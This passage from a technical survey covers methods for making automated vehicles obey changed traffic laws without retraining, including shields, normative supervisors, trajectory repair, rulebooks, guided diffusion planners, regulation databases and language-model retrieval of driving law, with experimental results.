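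### Shields

A shield is a program that calculates where an action could lead and blocks it if it could cause a violation that nothing could then prevent. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues developed shielding for reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), which mentions red lights, speed limits and lane keeping as rules that a car's shield could enforce.

The method works for safety specifications, which are rules whose violation always shows up at some definite moment. "Never cross on red" is one. "Eventually reach the destination" isn't, because however long the journey has lasted, the car could still arrive. Building a shield takes four steps:

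1. A program turns the formula into an automaton, a finite set of situations with a record of which actions and observations lead from one to another. The automaton marks every situation in which the rule has been broken.
2. An engineer supplies a coarse model of the environment, also with finitely many situations. It must allow for everything that the real environment might do.
3. The two together form a game. The environment makes a move, the agent answers with an action, and the agent loses if the rule is ever broken.
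4. A solver finds the winning region, the set of situations from which the agent can avoid losing forever, whatever the environment does.

At run time the shield allows an action only if it keeps the agent in the winning region.

Alshiekh and colleagues work through the example of a water tank whose level must stay below its capacity of 100 litres. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds. The resulting game has 602 situations, and its solution forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. This limit isn't stated in the rules but follows from them, because three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would raise the level from 93 litres to 99, but from 94 to 100.

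If the rule changed so that the valve had to keep its setting for five seconds instead of three, the tank could gain 10 litres before the valve closed, so a new shield would forbid opening it above 89 litres. The engineer would change one number in the rule, and the solver would work out how much earlier the agent has to act. The same reasoning applies to a car that has to brake well before a stop line.

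A shield can sit before the agent and give it a list of permitted actions at each step, or sit after the agent and replace an action only if it is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the second design works even when the agent follows a fixed policy and has no information about the shield, as is the case for a trained car under a new law. The agent can also rank its actions, and the shield then takes the first safe one. A policy like that of Liu and colleagues already estimates a value for every action, so it could provide this ranking without further training.

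The shield interferes only as much as the model requires. If the model includes the possibility that any neighbouring car might swerve at any moment, the shield has to block every action that would be unlawful or unsafe if one did, and the self-driving car may hardly move. The guarantee no longer holds when real drivers do something the model leaves out.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) address this dependence on a model in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Most shielding methods assume that the designer knows the safety-relevant behaviour of the environment, but according to the paper this is seldom true. Their method accepts a set of possible probabilities for each transition. It counts a policy as safe if, under the worst probabilities in these sets, the policy satisfies a temporal-logic formula with at least a chosen probability. They prove that the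 shield admits all the policies that are safe in this sense and no others. The designer can obtain the sets by sampling, so does not need to know the probabilities in advance.

### A legal reasoner in front of the policy

Temporal logic is less convenient for rules with many exceptions and conflicts. In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues use defeasible deontic logic instead. Deontic logic deals with obligations, prohibitions and permissions. "Defeasible" means that a rule's conclusion holds unless a stronger rule supports the opposite conclusion.

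To allow right turns on red, a drafter using temporal logic has to edit the red-light formula, while one using defeasible logic can leave the red-light rule as it is, add the exception as a separate rule, and give it priority. The second approach is closer to how legislators amend a code.

The supervisor checks the agent's list of possible actions before the trained policy chooses one. At each step, it translates the situation into logical facts and passes them to a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from rules. The supervisor then removes the prohibited actions, and the policy picks the best of those that remain. If every action violates at least one norm, the supervisor scores each action by the number of norms it complies with minus the number it violates, and passes the highest-scoring actions to the policy.

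The prover also needs definitions that link the norms to the agent's actions. Neufeld and colleagues tested the supervisor on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which a character moves through a maze, eats food pellets and avoids ghosts. After it eats a special pellet, it can eat the ghosts for 200 points each. Their first norm prohibits eating ghosts, but the agent can only move in one of four directions or stop. Under a second kind of norm, therefore, moving north counts as eating a ghost if an edible ghost is within reach of the next cell to the north.

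The main experiment comes close to the question of changing a law after training. The team trained a policy that had learned to hunt ghosts, then ran it for 100 games under each of several sets of norms:

| Norms in force | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 1,503.5 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Eat no ghosts | 92% | 1,211.7 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
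| Eat no blue ghosts | 94% | 1,413.8 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Eat no blue ghosts and avoid risky places | 87% | 1,336.2 | 0.00 | 0.88 |

The same policy followed three different sets of norms almost perfectly. The ban on all ghosts lowered the average score by 292 points, less than the 340 points the policy had earned from 1.7 ghosts per game. With only 100 games in each row, the differences in the share of games won could be due to chance.

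The few violations show the limits of checking only the next move. Pac-Man could end up in a corner or between two ghosts, with no permitted move left. It could also eat the special pellet and a ghost in the same move, which the prohibition did not cover because the ghost was not yet edible before the move. From the supervisor's log of violations, the team identified four places in the maze where such problems occurred and added a norm that kept Pac-Man out of them when a ghost was near. A shield with a suitable model would have found such places by calculation.

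A maze with five possible actions is far simpler than a street, and the ghosts move at random. In a follow-up, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues explicitly aim to handle changing values and requirements that appear to contradict each other. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) develops ways for an agent to learn from the prover's conclusions. This training puts the norms back in the agent's weights, so the supervisor would still have to correct the agent if the norms changed later.

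On the road, a filter of the same type can remove whole manoeuvres. Manas and colleagues describe a system by Han and colleagues that connects a planner to a database of traffic regulations. The system identifies the scene with image and language processing, retrieves the rules that apply, and disables the manoeuvres they forbid, such as lane changes for overtaking in a no-passing zone. When the law changes, the database can be updated to match. The planner switches between hand-written driving states, such as lane keeping and yielding, so the system does not show how well the filter would work with a learned policy.

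### Repairing a plan instead of replacing it

When Liu and colleagues' monitor finds a violation, the backup policy discards the learned policy's whole plan, even though often only the last part breaks the rule. *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Xing and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that keeps the lawful beginning of a plan and changes the rest. The program sits between the planner and the car's controls and needs only the planned trajectory, so in principle the planner could be a neural network.

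They write the rules in signal temporal logic, which adds time limits to the operators and also measures how far a trajectory is from satisfying or breaking a formula. Their stop-line rule requires the car to stand in front of the line for three seconds before it enters the junction. Before the car drives, a program breaks this rule into five statements, at least one of which must hold throughout the plan:

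- The line was not ahead of the car one step earlier.
- The line is still ahead of the car.
- No stop sign applies.
- A traffic light governs the junction.
- The car has already stood in front of the line for three seconds.

If a planned trajectory makes all five statements false, a satisfiability solver looks for a way to make the rule true. Such a solver is a program that assigns "true" or "false" to statements so that a logical formula holds. This one first tries to change the statements closest to switching. A second solver then checks whether the car can physically make the chosen statement true.

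In one test, the planned trajectory crossed the line 3.0 seconds ahead. The satisfiability solver first tried changing the first statement, but no manoeuvre could do so because that statement concerns the past. Its second attempt was to keep the line ahead of the car. The second solver found that the car could follow the original plan for 2.4 seconds and still stop by braking fully. From that point, it computed all the positions the car could reach without breaking the rule and looked for a smooth trajectory within them. The program returns a repaired trajectory only after finally checking it against the original rule. If no repair exists, a separate planner has to minimize the violation or bring the car to a safe state.

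Lin and colleagues tested the method on 150 scenes from drone recordings of German roads in which a driver had broken a rule. They compared it with two planners that compute a new trajectory from scratch. One solves an optimisation problem with the rules as constraints, and the other samples possible paths. The table gives the share of cases in which each method found a lawful trajectory:

| Method | Safe distance and speed limit | Stop line | Priority at junctions |
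|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 98.5% | 98.9% | 75.0% |
| New plan by optimisation | 97.7% | 69.7% | 33.3% |
| New plan by sampling | 98.4% | 67.0% | 32.4% |

Repairs took 114 milliseconds on average, and more than 96 per cent took less than 200. The two replanning methods took over a second in the more complex examples.

The planner in the last row works like the backup policy of Liu and colleagues, in that both sample targets, draw polynomial curves to them and filter the results. On the priority rule, this planner failed in two-thirds of the cases. In one of them, its first 270 samples contained no acceptable path, and it needed 5,508 to find one. The backup policy in the Winter Olympics case needed only eight samples, but it had an empty lane to its right and there was only one other vehicle. The recorded scenes are harder because the violation was only seconds away, and in some of them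 no lawful trajectory existed. Even so, the results suggest that a backup policy that does well in a simple test could often fail at a busy junction.

These are the most detailed test results for overriding unlawful plans, but they concern human drivers' trajectories and fixed rules. Lin and colleagues assume that the formulas do not change while the car is in service. A new formula would need the same offline preparation as the old ones, which does not change the planner. If it contained a new kind of atomic statement, the team would also have to train a small statistical model to estimate how close that statement is to switching between true and false. This model only helps the solver choose what to try first. For the safe-distance rule, replacing the model with an older measure that needs no training raised the average computing time from 127 to 157 milliseconds.

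The team also ran the repair program in a closed loop in CARLA, with a planner that accounted for speed limits and traffic lights but few other rules. The program made the car stop at the stop line and yield to oncoming traffic before a left turn, although the planner kept proposing trajectories that broke these rules.

Finally, they installed it in a Volkswagen van whose planner included no formal traffic rules. The van stopped just in front of a marked stop line, as the rule required, but it waited about five seconds instead of three because its sensors' software slowed the computer. Lin and colleagues suggest that a shorter waiting time in the formula could compensate for the delay. This would not require changing the planner.

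## Planning with explicit rules at run time

Monitors, backup policies and repair programs act only after the learned policy has produced a plan. If the policy produces several plans, a monitor can choose the best lawful one, but it can't add another. In *Beyond Waypoint Regression*, Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues (2026) show a scene in which every path proposed by SparseDrive, a learned planner, entered a junction even though roadside equipment had signaled by radio that the light was red. The paths were so alike that reranking them could not produce a lawful one.

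The alternative is to apply the rules while the trajectory is being planned. A learned policy can leave the path to a planner that is given the rules, an optimiser can do all the planning with the rules included in the optimisation problem, or guidance can steer a generative model towards lawful trajectories as it produces them.

### A learned manoeuvre and a rule-based path

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Policy-Guided Planning for Autonomous Driving*, Rong and Luan (2020) use a learned policy to choose the manoeuvre and a conventional planner to compute the path. The planner receives both the manoeuvre and the traffic rules as formal specifications. It cannot always satisfy all of them, for instance when another car occupies the lane the policy chose, so it violates them as little as possible. If the law changes, an engineer edits the specifications, and the learned policy still chooses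 the manoeuvre.

The design partly answers Liu and colleagues' objection that an unlawful manoeuvre can make the path unlawful too, because the planner treats the policy's output as a suggestion. In the Winter Olympics case, the policy would suggest moving left into the reserved lane. If the planner had to follow that suggestion, every path would be unlawful. But it can keep the car in its lane if it counts breaking the law as worse than ignoring the suggestion.

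Ranking the law first solves only part of the problem. The policy would keep proposing the closed lane, the planner would keep rejecting it, and the car might sit behind the slow vehicle although the lane to its right was free. Rong and Luan feed each proposal the planner does not follow back into the reward, so that the policy learns which manoeuvres the road and the car can support. But this happens in training, so a policy with fixed weights cannot learn that a change in the law has made a manoeuvre useless.

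In *A Safe Hierarchical Planning Framework for Complex Driving Scenarios* (2021), the learned part instead coordinates a set of low-level controllers, each designed to be safe. If every controller also obeyed the new law, no choice by the learned part could break it, but the engineer would have to update all the controllers.

### Rules as constraints or costs

Model predictive control (MPC) can do without a learned policy. Several times a second, a program computes the best sequence of controls for the next few seconds, applies the first one, and starts again from the new situation. With xₜ for the car's state, uₜ for the control and vₜ for the speed, a planner with a 30 km/h limit solves

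minimise c(x₀, u₀) + c(x₁, u₁) + …, subject to xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ) and vₜ ≤ 30

The cost c covers factors such as comfort and progress, and f is a model of how the car moves. An engineer can change the limit by replacing one number, and can add a new kind of rule by writing a new line, provided the rule can be expressed in quantities the planner can compute. Only the surrounding parts of the system, such as sign recognition and the prediction of other cars, may still be learned.

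Manas and colleagues distinguish hard constraints, which every plan must satisfy, from soft ones, which add a penalty to the optimiser's objective when broken. Hard constraints can leave the optimiser with no solution. For example, a car limited to braking at 3 m/s² needs about 21 metres to slow from 50 to 30 km/h, so if it first detects a 30 km/h sign from 10 metres away, no plan can meet the limit by the time it reaches the sign.

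A soft constraint never rules out every plan, but the car may break the rule if the gain outweighs the weighted penalty, as in Gigaflow. With many rules, the engineer also has to balance the weights, and raising one can change how well the car follows the other rules.

### Rulebooks

A rulebook replaces the weights with an order of priority. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed the idea for the cars of nuTonomy, a subsidiary of the supplier Aptiv, in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). They define a rule as a function r that gives every possible outcome a violation score, which is 0 for full compliance and rises with the seriousness of the violation.

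The way a rule scores violations matters when the car can't comply. If every trajectory that exceeds the speed limit scores 1, then once the car has to exceed it, slowing down again doesn't improve the score. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest excess.

A rulebook is a set of such rules, some of which outrank others. An outcome x is at least as good as an outcome y if the following holds:

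for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-priority rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y)

Trajectory x may do worse than trajectory y on a rule only if x does better on a more important one. If the rulebook ranks every pair of rules, the planner compares two trajectories on the top rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie. No amount of time saved can then justify breaking a higher-ranked rule. An optimiser can apply the same order by minimising the violation of the top rule, fixing that minimum as a constraint, and then moving on to the next rule.

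Suppose a van has broken down and fills the car's lane. A solid line separates the lane from an empty one for oncoming traffic. The car can stop two metres behind the van, pass it closely, or pass it with more room, which takes longer. None of these causes a collision. The scores below are invented for illustration, and the last column belongs to a rule that is not yet in force:

| Trajectory | Blocked by the van | Time over the solid line | Shortfall from a 1.5 m gap |
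|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | 0 s | 0 m |
| Pass closely | 0 | 3 s | 1 m |
| Pass widely | 0 | 4 s | 0 m |

If the solid-line rule outranks the blockage rule, the car stops and waits. If the blockage rule ranks higher, the car crosses the line and passes closely because this keeps it over the line for less time.

Now the city requires drivers to leave 1.5 metres when they pass a stopped vehicle. Blockage still outranks the line, and the engineer has to decide where the new rule goes:

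| Place of the new rule | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below both old rules | Pass closely | Pass widely | Stop |
| Between blockage and the line | Pass widely | Pass closely | Stop |
| Above both old rules | Pass widely | Stop | Pass closely |

If the new rule is at the bottom of the list, it has no effect here, and the car still passes half a metre from the van. If the rule is in the middle, the car leaves a wide gap when it passes. If the rule is at the top, stopping also ranks above passing closely, so the car would wait if something prevented it from leaving a wide gap.

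Censi and colleagues prove that adding a rule below all the others never reverses an existing preference, but adding it anywhere else can. This is awkward when the law changes, because the lowest rank is the only one sure to preserve the car's earlier behaviour, and it also gives the new rule the least influence. Adding one formula is easy, but someone has to rank it and check how its rank affects the old rules.

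A rulebook can also leave two rules unranked. If the blockage rule outranks both the line rule and the gap rule, and neither of those outranks the other, then passing closely and passing widely are not comparable, and the planner may choose either. Censi and colleagues consider this freedom useful. They want regulators to set the priorities that concern safety and liability, and manufacturers to set the rest.

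In tests, the planner of nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe, chose different paths when its rules were ranked in different orders. With lane keeping ranked above clearance, the planned path stayed in the lane and passed close to a stationary vehicle. With clearance ranked higher, the path crossed the lane boundary to leave more room. In a second test, two oncoming vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, too close for the car to avoid a collision. When all collisions counted equally, the planner steered the car into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to slow down. When the rules gave priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault, the planner kept it in its lane.

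The company's production rulebooks had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. They propose a base rulebook for the rules most countries share, with regional rules added. Some values, such as the clearance from obstacles, can be learned from local driving while the safety rules keep higher priority.

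### Driving quality without a learned policy

*TrafficSignBench* (2026) criticises explicit planners on much the same grounds as Liu and colleagues, that hand-written logic copes badly with complex or unfamiliar scenes. The measurements are more mixed. Zheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance*, compared their learned Diffusion Planner with PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that follows the centre of the lane. All the tests were closed-loop, with scores out of 100:

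| Planner | nuPlan, other cars replay recordings | nuPlan, other cars react | Hard nuPlan scenes, replayed | Delivery vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92.84 | 92.12 | 65.08 | 80.95 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 89.87 | 82.80 | 75.99 | 92.08 |
| Diffusion Planner with rule-based refinement | 94.26 | 92.90 | 78.87 | not given |

The rule-based planner did better in the general nuPlan test but clearly worse in the hard scenes. It also did worse with a small delivery vehicle that shares bike lanes with cyclists and pedestrians. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to features tailored to nuPlan. The refinement in the last row creates several shifted versions of the learned plan and scores them. It improved the learned planner in all three nuPlan tests, so an explicit layer does not necessarily make driving worse.

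These figures are weak evidence of how well a planner follows traffic law, because the rules in PDM-Closed are mostly recipes for sensible driving and the nuPlan score leaves out red lights. An explicit planner may also contain no traffic law. The MPC planner used for comparison in *REINS* (2026), a test of a planner with executable rules, has no such rules. To compare the planners fairly, the test also scores them all against one common set of rules, and their ranking stays the same.

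### Steering a diffusion planner

A diffusion model is trained on recorded trajectories with random noise added, and it learns to recover the originals. To plan, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step until a trajectory remains. The Diffusion Planner takes ten steps, or about 0.05 seconds, to produce an eight-second plan and predictions for nearby vehicles.

The steps leave room for a rule to intervene. Let q(x) be the probability that the trained model gives to a trajectory x, and let E(x) be an energy, a number that is higher the more x breaks the rule. Guidance aims to draw trajectories from a new distribution:

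p(x) ∝ q(x) · e^(−E(x))

A trajectory is now likely only if it resembles the recorded driving and also has a low energy. Taking logarithms and then gradients turns the product into a sum:

∇ log p(x) = ∇ log q(x) − ∇E(x)

The gradient ∇ log q(x) is the direction in which a trajectory becomes more like the recordings, and the network has learned to estimate it. At denoising step t, the trajectory xₜ is still too noisy for anyone to judge its speed. Zheng and colleagues therefore apply E to x̂, the network's current guess at the finished trajectory. With s for the network's estimate, the update is

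s̃(xₜ, t) = s(xₜ, t) − ∇E(x̂)

The sampler follows s̃ instead of s. When the law changes, an engineer edits E or adds another energy term to it, and the weights that produce s and x̂ stay the same.

The update needs the gradient of E, so a formula that returns only 0 or 1 will not work. Under a 30 km/h limit, such a formula returns the same value at 50 km/h as at 49, so its gradient is zero and the sampler gets no direction. If the energy is instead (v − 30)² for speeds v above 30 km/h and 0 below, its gradient is 40 at 50 km/h and 2 at 31 km/h, so the correction is large when the car is far over the limit and zero once it complies.

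Signal temporal logic, which Lin and colleagues used to repair plans, is a general way to compute such scores. Its measure of compliance, robustness, is positive when a trajectory complies with a rule and negative when it does not. For "always stay below 30", the robustness is 30 minus the highest speed, or −20 for a car that reaches 50. Changing the path does not affect conditions such as the hour or the type of vehicle, so they have no useful gradient, but they can switch an energy on and off.

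Writing a good energy function still takes some skill. Zheng and colleagues advise that its gradient should be smooth, similar in size across situations, and zero when nothing is wrong. They also found it better to control speed indirectly, through the length of the planned path.

### What guidance achieves and what it costs

The most detailed figures come from simulated traffic. In *Guided Conditional Diffusion for Controllable Traffic Simulation*, Zhong, Rempe and colleagues (2022) trained a diffusion model, without any rules, on recorded driving, then guided it with the robustness of a formula. They tested it on 100 recorded scenes, continuing each for 20 seconds in closed loop. Without guidance, 30.1 per cent of cars failed, meaning they collided or left the road. The realism deviation, which measures how far the accelerations and jerks of the generated cars differ from those in the recordings,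 was 0.396.

| Rule | Violation without guidance | Violation with guidance | Realism deviation with guidance | Failures with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 1.380 | 0.019 | 0.359 | 16.5% |
| Drive at half the recorded speed | 2.662 | 0.150 | 0.855 | 17.9% |
| No collisions | 0.172 | 0.040 | 0.569 | 27.1% |
| Stay on the road | 0.369 | 0.341 | 0.501 | 45.5% |

Each rule has its own measure of violation, so only figures in the same row are comparable. Guidance almost eliminated speeding and made the driving slightly more realistic. But the recordings contained no legal limits, so the team set each scene's limit at a speed that three-quarters of the moving vehicles already respected. Halving every car's speed is a bigger change, and it more than doubled the realism deviation. Some of that increase is unavoidable, because slowed traffic must differ from the recordings. Guidance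 hardly helped cars stay on the road, and more of them failed.

The guided version also generated several trajectories and kept the most compliant one. Zhong and colleagues measured the effects of guidance and selection separately for the speed limit. Choosing among finished trajectories reduced the violation only from 1.380 to 1.327, while guidance alone reduced it to 0.039. This is the clearest evidence for applying a rule during planning, although it comes from a traffic simulator in which many cars crash, not from a planner fit to drive a car.

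Zheng and colleagues report individual cases of guidance with the Diffusion Planner but no benchmark score for the guided version; their nuPlan scores are for the planner without guidance. In one case, they withheld the speed limits from the planner's input and set target speeds between 10 and 14 m/s, which the car followed closely. In another, guidance against collisions made the car leave the road to avoid a vehicle approaching from behind. When they added a second energy to keep the car on the road, it stayed there and still avoided the other vehicle. Each energy improves only the behavior it measures, so an energy for a new law may need to be combined with others.

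The formula for p(x) also implies that guidance will struggle to produce a manoeuvre the model gives almost no probability, even if its energy is low. A law that closes a lane requires large lane changes, which Zheng and colleagues report their planner handles poorly because the recordings contain few of them.

Two later designs train with the rules and lose some of this flexibility. Meng and Fan (2025), in *Diverse Controllable Diffusion Policy with Signal Temporal Logic*, generate extra training trajectories that satisfy formulas with varied parameters. Their policy had the highest rule satisfaction and the fewest collisions of the methods they compared in closed loop, and its behaviour changes with the parameters entered at test time. Like the rule-conditioned policy, it depends on what training covered. *Learning to Explain While Planning* (2026) adds six rule costs to the training of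 the Diffusion Planner and adjusts a small set of extra weights, so changing one of those rules would require more training.

### Penalties that need no gradient

Some methods use a rule score without differentiating it. *Guiding Neuro-Symbolic Scenario Generation with Spatio-Temporal Logic* (2026) generates test scenes for self-driving cars by searching a scene generator's internal representation for scenes that score well on a logical formula.

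Abouelazm and colleagues work with a list of candidates. Their planner generates 512 trajectories that the car could physically drive, in 16 groups of similar manoeuvres, and a network gives each one a cost between 0 and 100 at every time step. An outside source, such as a rule monitor, supplies a penalty E between 0 and 1, and the planner computes

new cost = (1 − E) × learned cost + E × 100

When E = 0, the planner uses the learned cost, and when E = 1, the cost is 100 regardless of what the network has learned. The formula needs only the value of E, so a yes-or-no rule is enough. The planner then blends the trajectories in each group, giving more weight to lower-cost ones, and picks the group with the lowest cost. To make the planner follow a new law, an engineer changes the source of E and leaves the other costs as learned.

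In the red-light scene, this planner found lawful paths where SparseDrive had none. Its candidates come from a model of the car's movement, so they cover far more of the car's possible movements than SparseDrive's do. Abouelazm and colleagues show only this scene and give no violation rate. They also do not score the blended trajectory again, so checking it with a monitor would still be worthwhile.

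In open-loop tests without the outside penalty, the new planner's positions on the nuScenes recordings were on average 0.71 metres from the human driver's, against 0.61 for a version of SparseDrive of almost the same size. The collision rates were 0.07 and 0.08 per cent respectively. On recordings from Germany that neither planner had trained on, the new planner was closer to the human driver, at 2.31 metres against 4.22, and its plans collided in 0.68 per cent of cases against 2.73.

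## Turning the text of a law into instructions a car can use

Every method so far needs the new rule in a technical form. A rule-conditioned policy needs a number, a monitor needs a formula, and a guided planner needs an energy or a penalty. But lawmakers write rules in ordinary language, such as "drivers must keep a safe distance". Before a car can follow such a rule, someone has to work out which conditions the car should detect and which limits it should calculate.

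Turning even a short law into instructions requires many details. On the example street, the temporary ban reserves the right-hand lane for buses from 7 to 9 a.m. The instructions must give the lane's position on the car's map and the dates when the ban applies. They must also specify whether the car may cross the lane to turn right, and whether the general duty to keep right still applies when the rightmost lane is closed.

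Experts can translate a law into instructions by hand, the authority that makes the rule can publish it as data, or a language model can translate the text.

### Translation by hand

Esterle and colleagues require a target language that can express the content of the law and that lets a program check a trajectory against it. Linear temporal logic meets both requirements. But they noted in 2020 that nobody had yet produced a valid and consistent set of formal traffic rules, even for a limited type of road. Their own set covers only dual carriageways.

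*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* describes manually turning selected provisions of the UK Highway Code on speed, following distance and priority into executable checks. The team listed the facts each provision depends on, such as the shape of the road, the weather and the positions of other road users, and wrote each fact as a true-or-false statement. A reasoning program called PyReason combines these statements into broader factors, which set the parameters of the check. If the road is wet, for instance, the check might require a longer following distance.

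Vague terms are the hardest part, because the text of the law often contains no number to copy. Manas and colleagues describe several places where researchers have found one:

- **Court rulings and rules of thumb.** For the "sufficient distance" in German law, Maierhofer and colleagues worked with legal experts and used court interpretations and the German rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speedometer reading.
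- **Driving data.** Yu and colleagues analysed hundreds of lane changes to find how far a car can drift sideways before it interferes with others.
- **Enforcement practice.** McLachlan and colleagues allow 5 per cent above the speed limit, because human drivers rarely face consequences for so small an excess.

The choice of source can determine whether a car is within the law. One common guideline sets the gap in metres at half the speed in km/h, which is 50 metres at 100 km/h. Another sets it at two seconds of travel, which is about 56 metres at the same speed. A car following at 53 metres meets the first guideline but not the second, although both are reasonable readings of "sufficient distance".

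Numbers taken from driving data reflect how people drove under the old law, so if a legislature wants larger gaps between cars, existing recordings cannot supply the new figure. An expert has to choose it or wait for new data from drivers who have adapted to the change.

The other difficulty is the work of encoding one jurisdiction's full traffic code and keeping it current. Manas and colleagues call this daunting, though they give no figure in hours or money. One proposal they describe would reduce the work by having legal experts write the rules in a restricted form of English, which a program would convert into logic the same way every time. The experts would still have to decide what each rule means, but they would not have to write formulas.

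### Rules published as data

An authority that makes a traffic rule could also publish it as data. The record for a bus lane rule, for example, would have fields for the stretch of road, the lane, the hours, the permitted vehicles and the date it takes effect. The car's software could use these fields to fill in a formula without interpreting any prose, and the authority, rather than each carmaker, would decide what the rule covers.

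In England, councils and other traffic authorities set most local restrictions, including speed limits, road closures and bus lanes, through legal documents called traffic regulation orders. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers require these authorities to supply the details of their orders in a standard digital form, and the Department for Transport has developed a central service, D-TRO, to collect them. The European road-data standard DATEX II has a part for traffic regulations, and the International Organization for Standardization has a series of documents on managing electronic traffic regulations. In the United States, the Federal Highway Administration began developing a prototype database of traffic regulations for automated vehicles in 2021, according to Manas and colleagues.

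California's Assembly Bill 1777, which became law in 2024, lets emergency officials send the operators of driverless fleets a geofencing message that marks out an area on the map. From July 2026, an operator has two minutes after receiving the message to direct its cars to leave or avoid that area. The message contains a place and a prohibition, which route-planning software can handle directly.

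Publishing rules as data works best for those that consist of places, hours and values, and helps much less with general duties. A database entry that requires a "safe distance" is no more precise than the sentence it came from, and a car must still judge who has priority before it can follow a duty to yield.

A car also has to connect the data to what is in front of it. *Traffic Regulation-aware Path Planning with Regulation Databases and Vision-Language Models* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, to do this. The model describes the view from the car's camera in words, and the system combines this description with a machine-readable database of regulations. Its planner drops manoeuvres that the rules forbid.

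Even a correct entry in the database has no effect if the car fails to detect the sign or marking that should trigger it.

### A driver's handbook and a language model

In 2022, the survey *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* described applying language processing to traffic regulations as largely unexplored. It predicted that such tools would help people compare the laws of different countries and partly automate how rules are formalised. By 2024, researchers were giving the text of the law directly to a language model and asking it how a car should drive.

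An early example is LLaDA, which Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation*, designed for both human drivers and automated cars. It needs four inputs in ordinary language: the current plan, a description of the scene, a description of anything unexpected, and the local driver's handbook. Suppose a driver from California plans to turn right at a red light in New York and another driver honks. LLaDA then works in three steps:

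1. The language model GPT-4 reads the plan and the unexpected event and picks one or two keywords, each no longer than two words.
2. A text search finds the paragraphs of the New York handbook that contain those keywords.
3. GPT-4 receives these paragraphs with the original plan and writes a new plan, which is not to turn right on red.

When the law changes, someone replaces the handbook, and neither GPT-4 nor the driving policy needs retraining. But the keyword search can miss a relevant paragraph that uses different words. GPT-4 then relies on what it learned in training, which may include the old law.

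Li and colleagues asked 24 people to judge LLaDA's instructions in eight cases, with the relevant local law in front of them. They report that 70.3 per cent of participants thought the instructions strictly followed the law and 82.8 per cent found them very or extremely helpful. Neither percentage gives a whole number of people out of 24, but they fit 135 and 159 of the 192 individual ratings (24 people times 8 cases). If the percentages are shares of ratings, at least 24 ratings called an instruction very or extremely helpful without calling it strictly lawful, which is a concern for tourists and especially for driverless cars.

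One of the published examples shows how easily this can happen. A Californian is driving on a German highway when an emergency vehicle comes up from behind, and LLaDA advises moving to the right. Li and colleagues present this as an adaptation to German practice, in which drivers form a corridor for the emergency vehicle. Yet they also explain that pulling over to the right is the American rule and is not standard in Germany, so by their own account LLaDA recommended what the driver would have done at home.

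They also ran 50 examples each of four situations (a stop sign, a red light, heavy rain and a pedestrian crossing the street) and found no dangerous instructions. The correct response to these situations is nearly the same everywhere, so the test measures general safety more than adherence to local law.

### Why the Singapore-to-Boston test says little about the law

Li and colleagues tested LLaDA with GPT-Driver, a language model that plans a car's trajectory and writes it out as text. They fine-tuned GPT-Driver on recordings from Singapore, where traffic keeps left, and tested it on recordings from Boston, where traffic keeps right. GPT-Driver planned a trajectory, LLaDA produced advice from the local rules, and GPT-Driver planned again using that advice. The advice reduced the average distance from the human driver's path from 0.63 to 0.62 metres, and the collision rate from 0.58 to 0.56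 per cent.

One centimetre is a tiny gain, but even a large one would not show that the car had become more lawful, because this open-loop test measures how close a plan is to one recorded trajectory. Stopping half a metre past the line at a red light is illegal, yet it produces a smaller error than using the next lane, about three metres away, which may be legal. If the recorded driver was speeding, a plan that obeys the limit scores worse than one that speeds too.

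The starting error is also suspiciously small. A car on the wrong side of the road would be at least a lane's width from the recorded path, so an average error of 0.63 metres suggests that the planner trained in Singapore was already on the correct side in Boston nearly all the time. If so, LLaDA had little to correct in this test.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that LLaDA was too slow to use in closed loop and that its advice depended heavily on the quality of the scene description. For automated cars, they proposed running it only when a separate detector flagged something unusual. That would not be enough to handle a change in the law, because a red light looks the same after a city bans right turns on red as it did before.

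### Judging each manoeuvre against retrieved law

*Driving with Regulation* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that searches the law by meaning instead of by keyword, and does so for every decision. Its document collection for Boston includes city regulations, Massachusetts traffic law, the state driver's manual, twelve court cases and ten unwritten driving norms.

GPT-4o examines the general layout in the camera images, then the signs, markings and road users that matter for the planned route. It writes a short description of the scene, and a second model turns this into a list of numbers that represents the description's meaning. The system compares this list with those of all the paragraphs in the collection and keeps the closest matches. It then splits these paragraphs into sentences and repeats the comparison to select the five closest sentences.

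GPT-4o receives the five sentences and a few candidate manoeuvres, such as turning left at constant speed, while accelerating or while slowing down. For each manoeuvre a, it makes two yes-or-no judgements. The first, l_c(a), is 1 if the manoeuvre breaks no mandatory rule. The second, l_s(a), is 1 if it also follows the retrieved safety guidelines. The car may choose from the set

A* = {a : l_c(a) = 1 and l_s(a) = 1}

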